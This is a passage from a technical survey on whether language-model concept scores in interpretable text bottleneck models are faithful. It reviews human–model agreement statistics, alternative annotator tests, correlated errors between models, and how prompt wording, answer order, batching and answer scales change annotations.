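Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the lower agreement on fake news to concepts that are hard to measure, such as "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 scored from the article alone. The fake articles in this dataset can read like ordinary news. One reports that Wells Fargo raised its third-quarter profit by 2% to $6 billion and was hiring again after a scandal. A reader would need the bank's accounts to know whether this is true.

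The question is mainly at fault, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Without outside sources, "uncertain" is the reasonable answer for both a person and GPT-4. A model with a search engine could check the bank's profit, but its score would no longer be faithful to the article.

Ludan and colleagues suggest a further difficulty with news. Whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, but the Text Bottleneck Model cannot make the answer to one question depend on the answer to another.

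The complete system still classified 75.5% of the news articles correctly, although a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task reached 95.0%. The scores evidently contained information that helped with classification, even though people often could not reproduce them. A user who read "Fact Checking" in an explanation would learn little about what that information was.

These results come from gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models would probably misread fewer reviews, so the restaurant figures may understate what a current pipeline can do. Better reading would improve the results on "Fact Checking" much less.

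### Whether people agree with one another

Low agreement between a model and people can mean that the model misread the text or that the definition was unclear. To help distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) also measured how well people agree with one another. They recruited 194 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and had at least three of them apply each definition to the same 25 texts. They counted only raters who passed an attention check and spent at least five minutes on the survey.

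The audit covered two tasks, recognising sarcasm and recognising science and technology news. The researchers chose them because the Text Bottleneck Model predicted better on the first and their own method predicted better on the second. For human–human agreement, they averaged kappa over all pairs of raters. For human–model agreement, they compared the model's labels with the raters' majority answer. The figures below are means ± standard deviations across features.

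| Task | Comparison | Features of Wang and colleagues | Text Bottleneck concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Human–human | 0.69 ± 0.26 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
| Sarcasm | Human–model | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.12 |
| Science and technology news | Human–human | 0.68 ± 0.28 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |
| Science and technology news | Human–model | 0.84 ± 0.26 | 0.43 ± 0.36 |

The Text Bottleneck concepts did poorly on both tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that if someone appeals a decision and a human reviewer applies the written definition, the reviewer will often reach a different score from the one the system used.

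This result is much worse than the one for restaurant reviews, but the two audits used different models and subjects. Here the small model gpt-4o-mini both invented and scored the Text Bottleneck concepts, whereas Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4. Sarcasm is also a harder subject than food, with concepts such as "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". The low figures therefore show how the design can perform with a small model on difficult material, and they don't contradict the earlier success with restaurants.

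These results cast doubt on judging a concept's clarity by inspection. In the Text Bottleneck Model's own evaluation, its developers marked an average of only 6% of concepts as subjective. The later audit used different datasets and a different model to write the concepts, but a definition can seem objective to its developers even when annotators disagree about how to apply it.

### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

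The human–model kappa (0.99) is higher than the human–human kappa (0.69) largely because the model is compared with a majority vote, which removes many individual annotators' mistakes. The gap alone therefore does not show that the model applies the definitions better than people do.

Suppose a feature has two equally common answers and raters make independent mistakes at the same rate. A kappa of 0.69 between two raters then implies that each is right on about 92% of the texts, and the majority of three on about 98%. An error-free annotator would have a kappa of 0.83 with a single rater and 0.96 with the majority. On the Text Bottleneck's sarcasm concepts, the same assumptions give an error-free annotator a kappa of about 0.71 with the majority, so random mistakes by the raters are not enough to explain the 0.26. The raters may also have interpreted "subtle irony" differently, in which case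 there is no single right answer.

The high figures for the features of Wang and colleagues are also partly due to search patterns, which hardly test a model's judgement. On science and technology news, five features that require reading had enough human ratings for a separate analysis. Human–human kappa on these averaged 0.39, well below the 0.68 for all the features and slightly below the 0.45 for the Text Bottleneck concepts. Two models agreed with each other far better on the same five features. In this small sample, the features that required interpretation were no clearer to human raters than the Text Bottleneck concepts.

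With 25 texts per feature, the kappa for any single feature is also imprecise. When kappa is 0.69 and the two answers are equally common, the standard error is about 0.14. Kappa is less reliable still for rare features. If a feature appears in one of the 25 texts and one of two raters misses it, the raters agree on 96% of the texts but their kappa is 0. The averages are more reliable than the individual values, and the difference between the two methods was statistically significant on both tasks.

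The clearly defined features of Wang and colleagues predicted sarcasm less accurately than the Text Bottleneck concepts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575 compared with 0.705. Guessing gives 0.5. Sarcasm depends on tone and context, which are hard to reduce to rules that different readers apply in the same way. A developer who keeps only the clearest concepts may therefore get faithful scores that are of little use for predicting the label. However, some of the Text Bottleneck's advantage came from concepts that nearly restate the question.

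### Ratings that do not test individual scores

In other human evaluations of bottlenecks, people judge whether a concept or an explanation seems sensible. This is an easier test to pass than a text-by-text comparison of scores. For CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a concept with the texts that had activated it most strongly, and the workers rated how well they matched on a scale from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a system combining the approaches of the Text Bottleneck Model and C³M. The two systems tied at 3.47 on short film reviews, and CB-LLM scored higher on the other three datasets.

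The competing system used labels from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for only 1,000 texts per dataset, so its rating doesn't reflect the quality of GPT-4's labels. CB-LLM's rating isn't evidence of how well a prompted language model annotates concepts either, because its training scores came from sentence embeddings.

Checking only the highest-scoring texts also misses most possible mistakes. A concept's top five texts could all match it while half of the other texts that mention it get low scores. Even the top five can include mismatches. For "Great chemistry between actors", they include a review that praises Salma Hayek's performance as Frida Kahlo and mentions no other actor. For "Clever and unexpected humor", they include one that seems to complain about a film's reliance on blows to the crotch and spit in the eye. Both reviews are on roughly the right topic, which may be what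 the embeddings detected.

In a second task, workers compared explanations from the two systems and preferred CB-LLM's in half the cases. An explanation can be convincing because it lists plausible reasons for the label, even if the text doesn't support them.

Sun and colleagues came closer to checking individual scores when they removed the concept "overpriced" from their model of Yelp reviews, which changed its prediction for 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, found complaints about price in 79% of those reviews. Unless the second model was wrong, the first had apparently predicted negative for the other 564 because of a complaint they did not contain. The same test for "Unappetizing food" found the concept in 85% of 370 reviews.

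In the clinical notes experiment in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, four clinicians rated how useful concepts were for predicting whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. Concepts from the paper's method averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods. The clinicians assessed questions such as whether a patient had a history of drug use, but did not check whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly for particular patients.

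The same work includes a simulation in which the outcome depended on five facts in patients' notes, including smoking and unemployment. The researchers counted a discovered concept as correct if the language model's scores for it had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with its scores for the true concept. They confirmed by hand that the matching concepts were closely related. This reasonably tests whether the search found the right concepts, but it provides little evidence that the scores are accurate, because a model that misreads a note in the same way for both concepts still produces a high correlation. For the general quality of such annotations, *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* relies on earlier work, including CHiLL, a 2023 system that extracts features from clinical notes.

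### What a small set of human labels can do

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* more directly compared image concepts learned from expert labels with those learned from the labels of vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. It found that the concepts learned from model labels could be substantially less accurate. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *Concepts Worth Having* and argue that interpretation requires accurate concepts, since an explanation that calls an apple "red" is useless if the model's "red" includes what people call orange.

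Debole and colleagues' remedy is to have experts label a small part of the data by hand. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then spreads these labels to other images, giving more weight to labelled images that the vision-language model represents as similar. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, they obtained more accurate concepts than systems that relied on the vision-language model alone. The Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which can help determine which concepts people should label next. The results are for images, but the idea may suit text pipelines, where the main obstacle to human labels is their cost.

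Human labels can also improve the prompt. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy), much as a text bottleneck uses its annotator, though they needed the labels to train probes on a model's internal activations. They defined each concept, had people label at least 360 examples by that definition, and revised GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy exceeded 90%.

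This suggests that a model can score an abstract concept well if someone defines it carefully and tests the prompt. But the examples were easier than ordinary text because GPT-4o wrote them to either contain the concept or leave it out. In one pair, a speaker either aims to reach a million followers this year, which shows ambition, or only needs the followers to see something. Testing also stopped once accuracy reached 90%, so accuracy on new examples could be lower. Repeating the procedure on 360 randomly chosen texts would yield only about 18 mentions of a concept that appears in 5% of texts, too few to estimate precisely how many the model misses.

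### Which concepts models score well

Agreement is highest for concepts that a reader can settle by pointing to a phrase. Reviewers usually say outright whether they liked the food or the service, and these two concepts have the highest estimated kappas in Tan and colleagues' data. A concept defined by a rule, such as whether an article contains a final score, requires even less judgement.

Agreement is lower when the evidence is spread across the whole text or depends on its tone, as with irony or the emotional effect of a film. It is also low when the answer lies outside the text, as with "Fact Checking". A better model or a clearer definition may help with tone, but questions that can't be answered from the text have to be removed.

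A concrete concept can still be difficult to score if its boundary is vague. For example, one review in the restaurant data mentions that the place has hip hop playing, which a careful reader could record under noise, ambiance or both. The response guides in the Text Bottleneck Model can specify how to score such cases, but only the ones their author anticipated.

Average agreement can be high even when the model scores some concepts badly. In the restaurant test by Ludan and colleagues, the mean exact match was 0.824 and the median 0.893, so some concepts did much worse than the typical one. Ten concepts would produce almost the same mean if nine of them scored 0.90 and the tenth scored 0.15, or if eight scored 0.90 and two scored 0.52. In the first case, the scores for one concept are nearly always wrong, and the prediction layer may give that concept its largest weight. Wang and colleagues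 found a human–model kappa of 0.43 for the Text Bottleneck's science and technology concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.36, which suggests a similar mixture of good and nearly worthless scores. An auditor needs to know the agreement for each concept, how often the concept occurs, and how heavily the prediction layer weights it.

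## What disagreement among humans and agreement among models can show

Comparisons with human scores treat people as the standard, which is harder to justify where careful readers disagree.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence. They chose one yes/no concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study at random. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, who are doctoral students, scored every text, while 165 crowd workers each scored 20 texts from one study. Everyone followed the same codebook. The researchers did not practise together or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them an understanding that the codebook did not contain.

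They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For disagreement among the models on a single text they used 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

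| Measure | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and human coders, without the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Share of texts on which models match one coder, when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The same share, when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
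| Disagreement among models, when the coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and models and people had trouble with the same texts. Subject expertise didn't remove the difficulty. When five specialists scored texts from two of the studies, they agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts the models disagreed about least, but only 60% of the time on the texts the models disagreed about most.

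A better codebook improved agreement on whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises dealt with the adversary's domestic politics. After Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. When agreement on a concept is low, the developer of a bottleneck therefore has reason to rewrite its definition before looking for a better annotator model.

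The human standard in this study was an alpha of 0.28, which is poor by the usual criteria of content analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than recent models did. Some of the low agreement among the paid raters who audited the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts may therefore come from inattention rather than vague definitions.

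### Bounds for texts without a single right score

If a text allows two defensible scores, choosing one of them makes later results look more certain than they are. Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds", which try both. Let Ŷᵢ be the recorded yes/no score of text i, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. The share θ of texts that express the concept then lies between

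(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ].

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. If 300 of 1,000 reviews clearly praise the service and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of reviews that praise it is between 30% and 40%.

Since people cannot check every text for ambiguity, the method uses disagreement among models as a first guess, Âᵢ, and corrects it with a random sample that people do check:

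Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ).

Here Sᵢ is 1 if people checked text i, and π is the probability of a check. If people check one text in ten, each ambiguous text they find that the models had treated as clear counts as ten.

The researchers applied the bounds to 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches to study which countries present it as a security issue. Of 200 passages they checked, 24 were ambiguous. One speaker called global warming a grave threat to humankind's survival but gave no role to the Security Council. Different defensible scores for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated regression coefficient. Two standard analyses that gave every passage a single label produced much narrower intervals.

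The scores were the outcome in that regression but are the inputs in a bottleneck, so the same formula does not bound the weights of the prediction layer. The idea still works for a single prediction. If a concept has a weight of 0.2 and its score could be either −1 or +1, the predicted rating is uncertain by 0.4 stars.

The simple version of the bounds assumes that the recorded scores of clear texts are correct. If every model misreads a clear text in the same way, this version does not detect the error. An extended version corrects such errors too, but it relies on people finding them in the random sample.

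### The alternative annotator test

"About as well as another person" can be turned into a decision rule. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model could replace a member of a group of at least three human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time. On each text, it compares how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators. Let ρ_f be the share of texts on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and ρ_h the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model wins against that person if a t-test rejects the hypothesis

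ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε,

after a correction for running several tests. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The margin ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a model and a crowd worker tie on 160 of 200 reviews, the model is closer to the others on 18 and the worker is closer on 22. Then ρ_f is 0.89 and ρ_h is 0.91, and the test statistic is

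t = (0.02 − 0.10) / 0.032 ≈ −2.5,

which is enough for a win. A model can therefore pass while matching the group slightly less well than a person would.

In one of the test's ten datasets, which closely resembles concept scoring, crowd workers judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews towards four aspects of the restaurant. Five of six models passed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each won against nine of the ten workers. With the same plain prompts, no model passed when rating summaries or comparing chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but did less well on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a bottleneck would need a separate test for each concept.

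The original test needs people who each label many of the same texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. A model passes if the replacement very probably raises disagreement, 1 − α, by less than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

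All eleven text models passed the test on restaurant reviews, where replacing one person with a model raised alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered alpha to 0.61 or less. High human agreement evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will match it. Very low human agreement makes the test too easy. Even random answers can pass when alpha is below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

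Both tests take the human group as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority answer. If most crowd workers rate the service as good whenever a reviewer enjoyed the evening, the ideal model does too. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. The higher alpha on restaurant reviews could mean that the models label the reviews more accurately than the average worker, or that they share the workers' biases.

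### Why equal agreement does not exclude a shared bias

A model can agree with people as much as they agree with each other and still have a bias they don't share. Suppose two people are each wrong about service on 15% of reviews, at random. They agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of reviews, and if half of the reviews praise the service, their kappa is 0.49. If annotator A from the earlier example replaces one of them, agreement is still 74.5% and kappa is still 0.49. A is also wrong on 15% of reviews, always in the direction of the task label, but the other person's errors are random. Comparing average agreement would therefore not reveal A's bias, even if thirteen models shared it.

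The fact that models and people struggle with the same texts does not settle whether the models' scores are faithful. A vague remark about the waiter divides people, and it also leaves a model the most room to rely on the reviewer's general mood. In the political science replications, the models disagreed more on the texts that divided people, so they did not all share one bias that fixed their answers. But an average disagreement of 0.25 corresponds to a vote of about 11 to 2, so most of them could still share a bias.

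Nakamura and colleagues tested each concept by itself, without a prediction layer or a label to predict, so their replications could not have shown whether scores lean towards a task label. Their results are good evidence that a mismatch between a model's score and one person's is often not due to a model error. They are much weaker evidence on whether the remaining errors are harmless in a bottleneck.

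### A second model as a screen

Developers without human labels may check one model against another. Wang and colleagues build this check into the search for features. Grok-4-fast proposes a feature and writes its definition, gpt-4o-mini labels the texts, and DeepSeek labels them again using only the definition. The program drops the feature if kappa between the two sets of labels is below 0.70, then tests whether the remaining features help prediction. Features defined by search patterns always pass, so the check can only remove features that require reading the text.

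The screen removes definitions that only their inventor can apply. None of the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts passed it; their average kappa was about 0.20.

They also derive a limit on the error rate of a feature that passes. It assumes that each feature has a true value for every text, that both models are wrong equally often (with probability η, below one half), that errors are as likely on true cases as on false ones, and that, given the true value, one model's errors are independent of the other's. The two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

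p_o = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

If each model answers yes on a share q of the texts, chance agreement is p_e = 1 − 2q(1 − q), and the formula for kappa gives

κ = 1 − η(1 − η) / [q(1 − q)].

Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, κ is at most 1 − 4η(1 − η), which equals (1 − 2η)². Solving for η gives

η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2.

At a kappa of 0.70, each model is wrong on at most 8.2% of texts.

Wang and colleagues use this to calculate how much the noise could hurt a classifier trained on the labels. In learning theory, the gap between such a classifier and the best one available has an upper bound proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of training texts. Noise multiplies this bound by at most 1 / (1 − 2η), which at the maximum error rate equals 1/√κ, or about 1.20 for a kappa of 0.70. A developer would need about 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as many texts to make up for it. The researchers call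 the result stylized because it treats each feature separately and ignores how errors in several features combine.

For rare concepts, many of the yes answers can be wrong even when the overall error rate is low. If both models answer yes on only 5% of texts, a kappa of 0.70 implies an error rate of 1.4% across all texts but 28% among the yes answers.

### What happens when the errors are not independent

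The limit depends most on the models' errors being independent. Two models with annotator A's bias might each be wrong about service on 15% of reviews, always in the direction of the label. If they copy the label on the same reviews, they agree perfectly. Even if each copies it on its own random half of the reviews where service and label differ, they agree on 85% of all reviews. Their kappa is then 0.70, so the feature passes the screen even though its scores leak the label, and the formula gives an error rate of at most 8.2% when the true rate is 15%. Two models that made as many errors, but at random across all reviews, would have a kappa of 0.49 and fail, even though their scores do not leak the label.

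Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if one model's errors include all of the other's. Putting this relation into the derivation above changes the limit to

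η ≤ ½ [1 − √(1 − (1 − κ) / (1 − r))].

| Correlation between the models' errors | Highest error rate at a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% |
| 0.20 | 10.5% |
| 0.40 | 14.6% |
| 0.56 | 21.8% |
| 0.70 | 50% |

The scores in the last row could pass even if they were unrelated to the concept. Errors can be correlated without deliberate bias. If some texts are harder than others for every annotator, as the political science replications suggest, annotators will tend to make errors on the same texts.

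Wang and colleagues looked for shared errors by comparing agreement between models with agreement between people. On the five science and technology features that required reading, the two models agreed with a mean kappa of 0.75, compared with only 0.39 for human raters. The models agreed more than the people did on four of the five features. The researchers took this as a sign that the models shared blind spots, and raised their estimate of the inflation factor from 1.20 to between 1.30 and 1.45.

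The gap between model and human agreement has other possible causes. Inattentive raters would lower human agreement, and the screen raises model agreement because it kept these features because the two models agreed on them. The Text Bottleneck Model's concepts, which were not screened this way, showed no such gap, with models agreeing at about 0.42 and people at 0.45. On sarcasm, the models agreed less than people did. Even if selection explains the gap, that is a poor defence of the screen, since choosing features for high agreement favours shared mistakes as well as clear definitions, and either can produce a high kappa.

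### How often models make the same mistakes

Studies of other tasks found that models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

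Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two responses is better. They made ten judges from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

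Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If errors in concept scoring were equally correlated, a kappa of 0.70 would allow an error rate of almost 22%, though nobody has shown that preference judgements and concept scores are alike in this respect.

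Choosing models from different companies, as Wang and colleagues did, seems to offer limited protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different providers, compared with 0.40 between models from a single provider. The correlation between strong and weak models was only 0.07. Gorbett and colleagues read true/false judgements from models' internal activations and found that pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations.

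Some errors that models share can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and separately about its opposite. One of the two must be false, so two models that accept both share an error. For a concept score, the two claims could be that a review praises the service and that it does not.

This check finds contradictions, so it misses a consistent bias. If two models conclude that the waiter was good because the reviewer was happy, both will accept the first claim and reject the second, and they will appear to confirm each other. To find that mistake, a person has to read texts on which the models agree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample, which may include some of these texts, but then directing further human review to texts on which the models disagree.

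## Experiments that vary the prompt, the scoring format, the sampling and the model

Researchers can partly check a score's faithfulness without human labels by scoring the same text for the same concept twice, with one setting changed. If a review gets +1 for service under one phrasing of the question and 0 under an equivalent phrasing, at least one of those scores is unfaithful. Matching scores are weaker evidence, because both can be wrong. Most of these experiments come from political science, content moderation, business research and essay grading, where a language model also applies a written definition but no prediction layer uses the result.

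### Wording and definitions

Scores should stay the same when a developer rewords a concept and change when the developer redefines it. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They collected four or five competing definitions for each of six concepts and paraphrased some of them without changing their requirements. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled each text as included, excluded or indeterminate. The ranges below cover the three models.

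| Concept | Labels that changed with a new definition | Labels that changed with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

New definitions always changed more labels than paraphrases did, so the models evidently used the definitions. The figures for the first three concepts would probably be lower on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included borderline cases. The low figures for hate speech are less reassuring than they look, because the models found it in at most 3.3% of the texts.

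The stricter of two definitions of assassination adds only the requirement that the target dies, so every text that meets it also meets the looser one. Yet of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it excluded 4.5% to 9.6% under the looser one. At least one of the two labels for each of those texts must be wrong. The models answered questions about the rules almost perfectly, so the errors seem to come from applying them.

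A concept's name can also override its definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped definitions among category names, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". On protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definition for 10.8% of texts and kept the original name for 55.8%. Fine-tuning on human labels made models keep the original names more often in all six combinations of model and dataset.

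These swaps contradict the ordinary meaning of the names, and the models were small. Mamaev and colleagues, by contrast, used definitions that all fit their names. The risk for a bottleneck comes from definitions that partly depart from a name's ordinary meaning. If a response guide defines "Service" to exclude delivery times, the annotator model may still give a review a lower score because it mentions a late pizza. A developer could test this by replacing the name with a neutral code and comparing the scores.

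Nakamura and colleagues switched six prompt components on or off, including the model's role, the topic definition and the classification rules, and ran all 2⁶ = 64 combinations through seven open models. For six of the models, classifications varied more across prompts when the human coders also disagreed about the text. For GPT-OSS-20B on the tasks with higher human agreement, disagreement across prompts averaged 0.041 when the coders agreed and 0.165, roughly a 58-to-6 split among the prompts, when they did not. Including the classification rules improved agreement with the coders most, but only by about three percentage points.

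Much larger effects appear in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), where models chose which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the clauses of the question moved the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the founder moved them by 85. But the experiment used one pair of descriptions with 20 repeats per condition, so it cannot show how large such effects are on a typical text. The models also had to forecast an outcome that the descriptions cannot settle.

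*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports that the automation exposure ratings of 99.8% of 1,000 work tasks stayed within one level across three rewordings of the prompt. The exact level changed more often, and so did whether a task counted as exposed. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard for a bottleneck that scores concepts as −1, 0 or +1, because the scores for praise and no mention are only one level apart.

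### Choosing among prompts

Even when changing the prompt or model has a small average effect, researchers can still have a lot of freedom to choose a convenient result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models and 199 prompts for 37 social science tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even state-of-the-art models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases.

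Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in these errors, compared with 21% for the characteristics of the task. Yet for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Both results can hold because someone who tries many combinations and keeps one can exploit the differences among them, even though no style of prompt is reliably better or worse. This is especially true when a result is close to the significance threshold.

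Bottleneck developers run a similar search when they try several prompts and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions. Like selecting concepts by accuracy, this can favour scores that leak the label. Choosing the prompt whose scores best match human scores for the concept reduces this risk, but doesn't eliminate it if the human scorers share the model's bias.

### Option order, examples and batches

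The order of the answers can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models that decide whether to flag content, and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33%. On another, Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%, while its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B changed less. A bottleneck that always lists "positive" first could bias all its concept scores in the same direction, so developers should vary the order and compare the results.

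Examples in a prompt show the model what a concept looks like, and their labels can also steer its predictions. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the 20 labelled reports of political violence most similar to the one being classified, its weighted F1 score rose from 0.548 to 0.774. Randomly chosen examples made the models worse. On the two tasks where similar examples helped substantially, a vote among the labels of the nearest examples, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. When the researchers changed the labels on the examples, the predictions moved towards the new labels. Examples can therefore pass on the mistakes of whoever labelled them, even if the written definition is sound.

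De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of reference images and batching in a concept bottleneck for images in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. A multimodal model marked whether bird photographs showed 293 features, such as a long tail. Adding 25 reference images per feature raised its agreement with human labels from 65.9% to 69.5%. Showing it one photograph per call instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement further, to 74.0%. The human labels contain many mistakes, so the differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. Sending photographs one at a time requires 25 times as many calls, which would have raised the cost of annotating ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

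Scoring texts in batches can cause larger failures. Mamaev and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts per call. Under one definition of fake news, it labelled every text in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "excluded". When they repeated one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. This batch-wide instability accounts for the entire 22.2% paraphrase effect in the table, so that figure is weak evidence about paraphrasing.

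Scoring all the concepts for a text in one call could save many pipelines money, but it can also change the scores. Camuffo and colleagues had models rate one business venture on ten criteria from 0 to 100, either in one call or in separate calls. GPT-4o's ratings for the structure of the summary differed by 15 points between joint and separate scoring. Reordering the criteria within a joint call changed some ratings by up to 12 points.

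### Yes or no, five points or a hundred

The answer scale can also change a model's judgement. Camuffo and colleagues presented the statement that one business model was better than another and asked for a yes or no, a rating on a five-point scale, or a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" in the yes/no format but leaned towards "yes" when giving a rating or a probability. A developer therefore cannot assume that splitting 0–100 scores at 50 will reproduce the yes/no answers.

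A program can also get a graded score by reading the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or the letter "A", instead of asking the model for a number. In 100 repeats of one prompt, GPT-4o's probability for "A" ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Rounding would have given the same category every time, but a prediction layer using the raw probability would have received a different input on each run. Near 0.5, variation of this size would also change the category. Graded scores also allow more leakage.

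Models often compress a scale by avoiding its ends. If s is the true score and m the middle of the scale, the average recorded score is roughly

m + c(s − m), with c between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this pattern when models scored patients' clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of 597 drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that humans had scored 5.

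Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, since any mistake about a 0 must be too high and any mistake about a 5 too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human scores. GPT-5 made these errors on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. GPT-5 also scored 26 drawings as 5 when they deserved a 4, more than the number it correctly scored as 5, so it seems to have both avoided the top score and had trouble telling a 4 from a 5.

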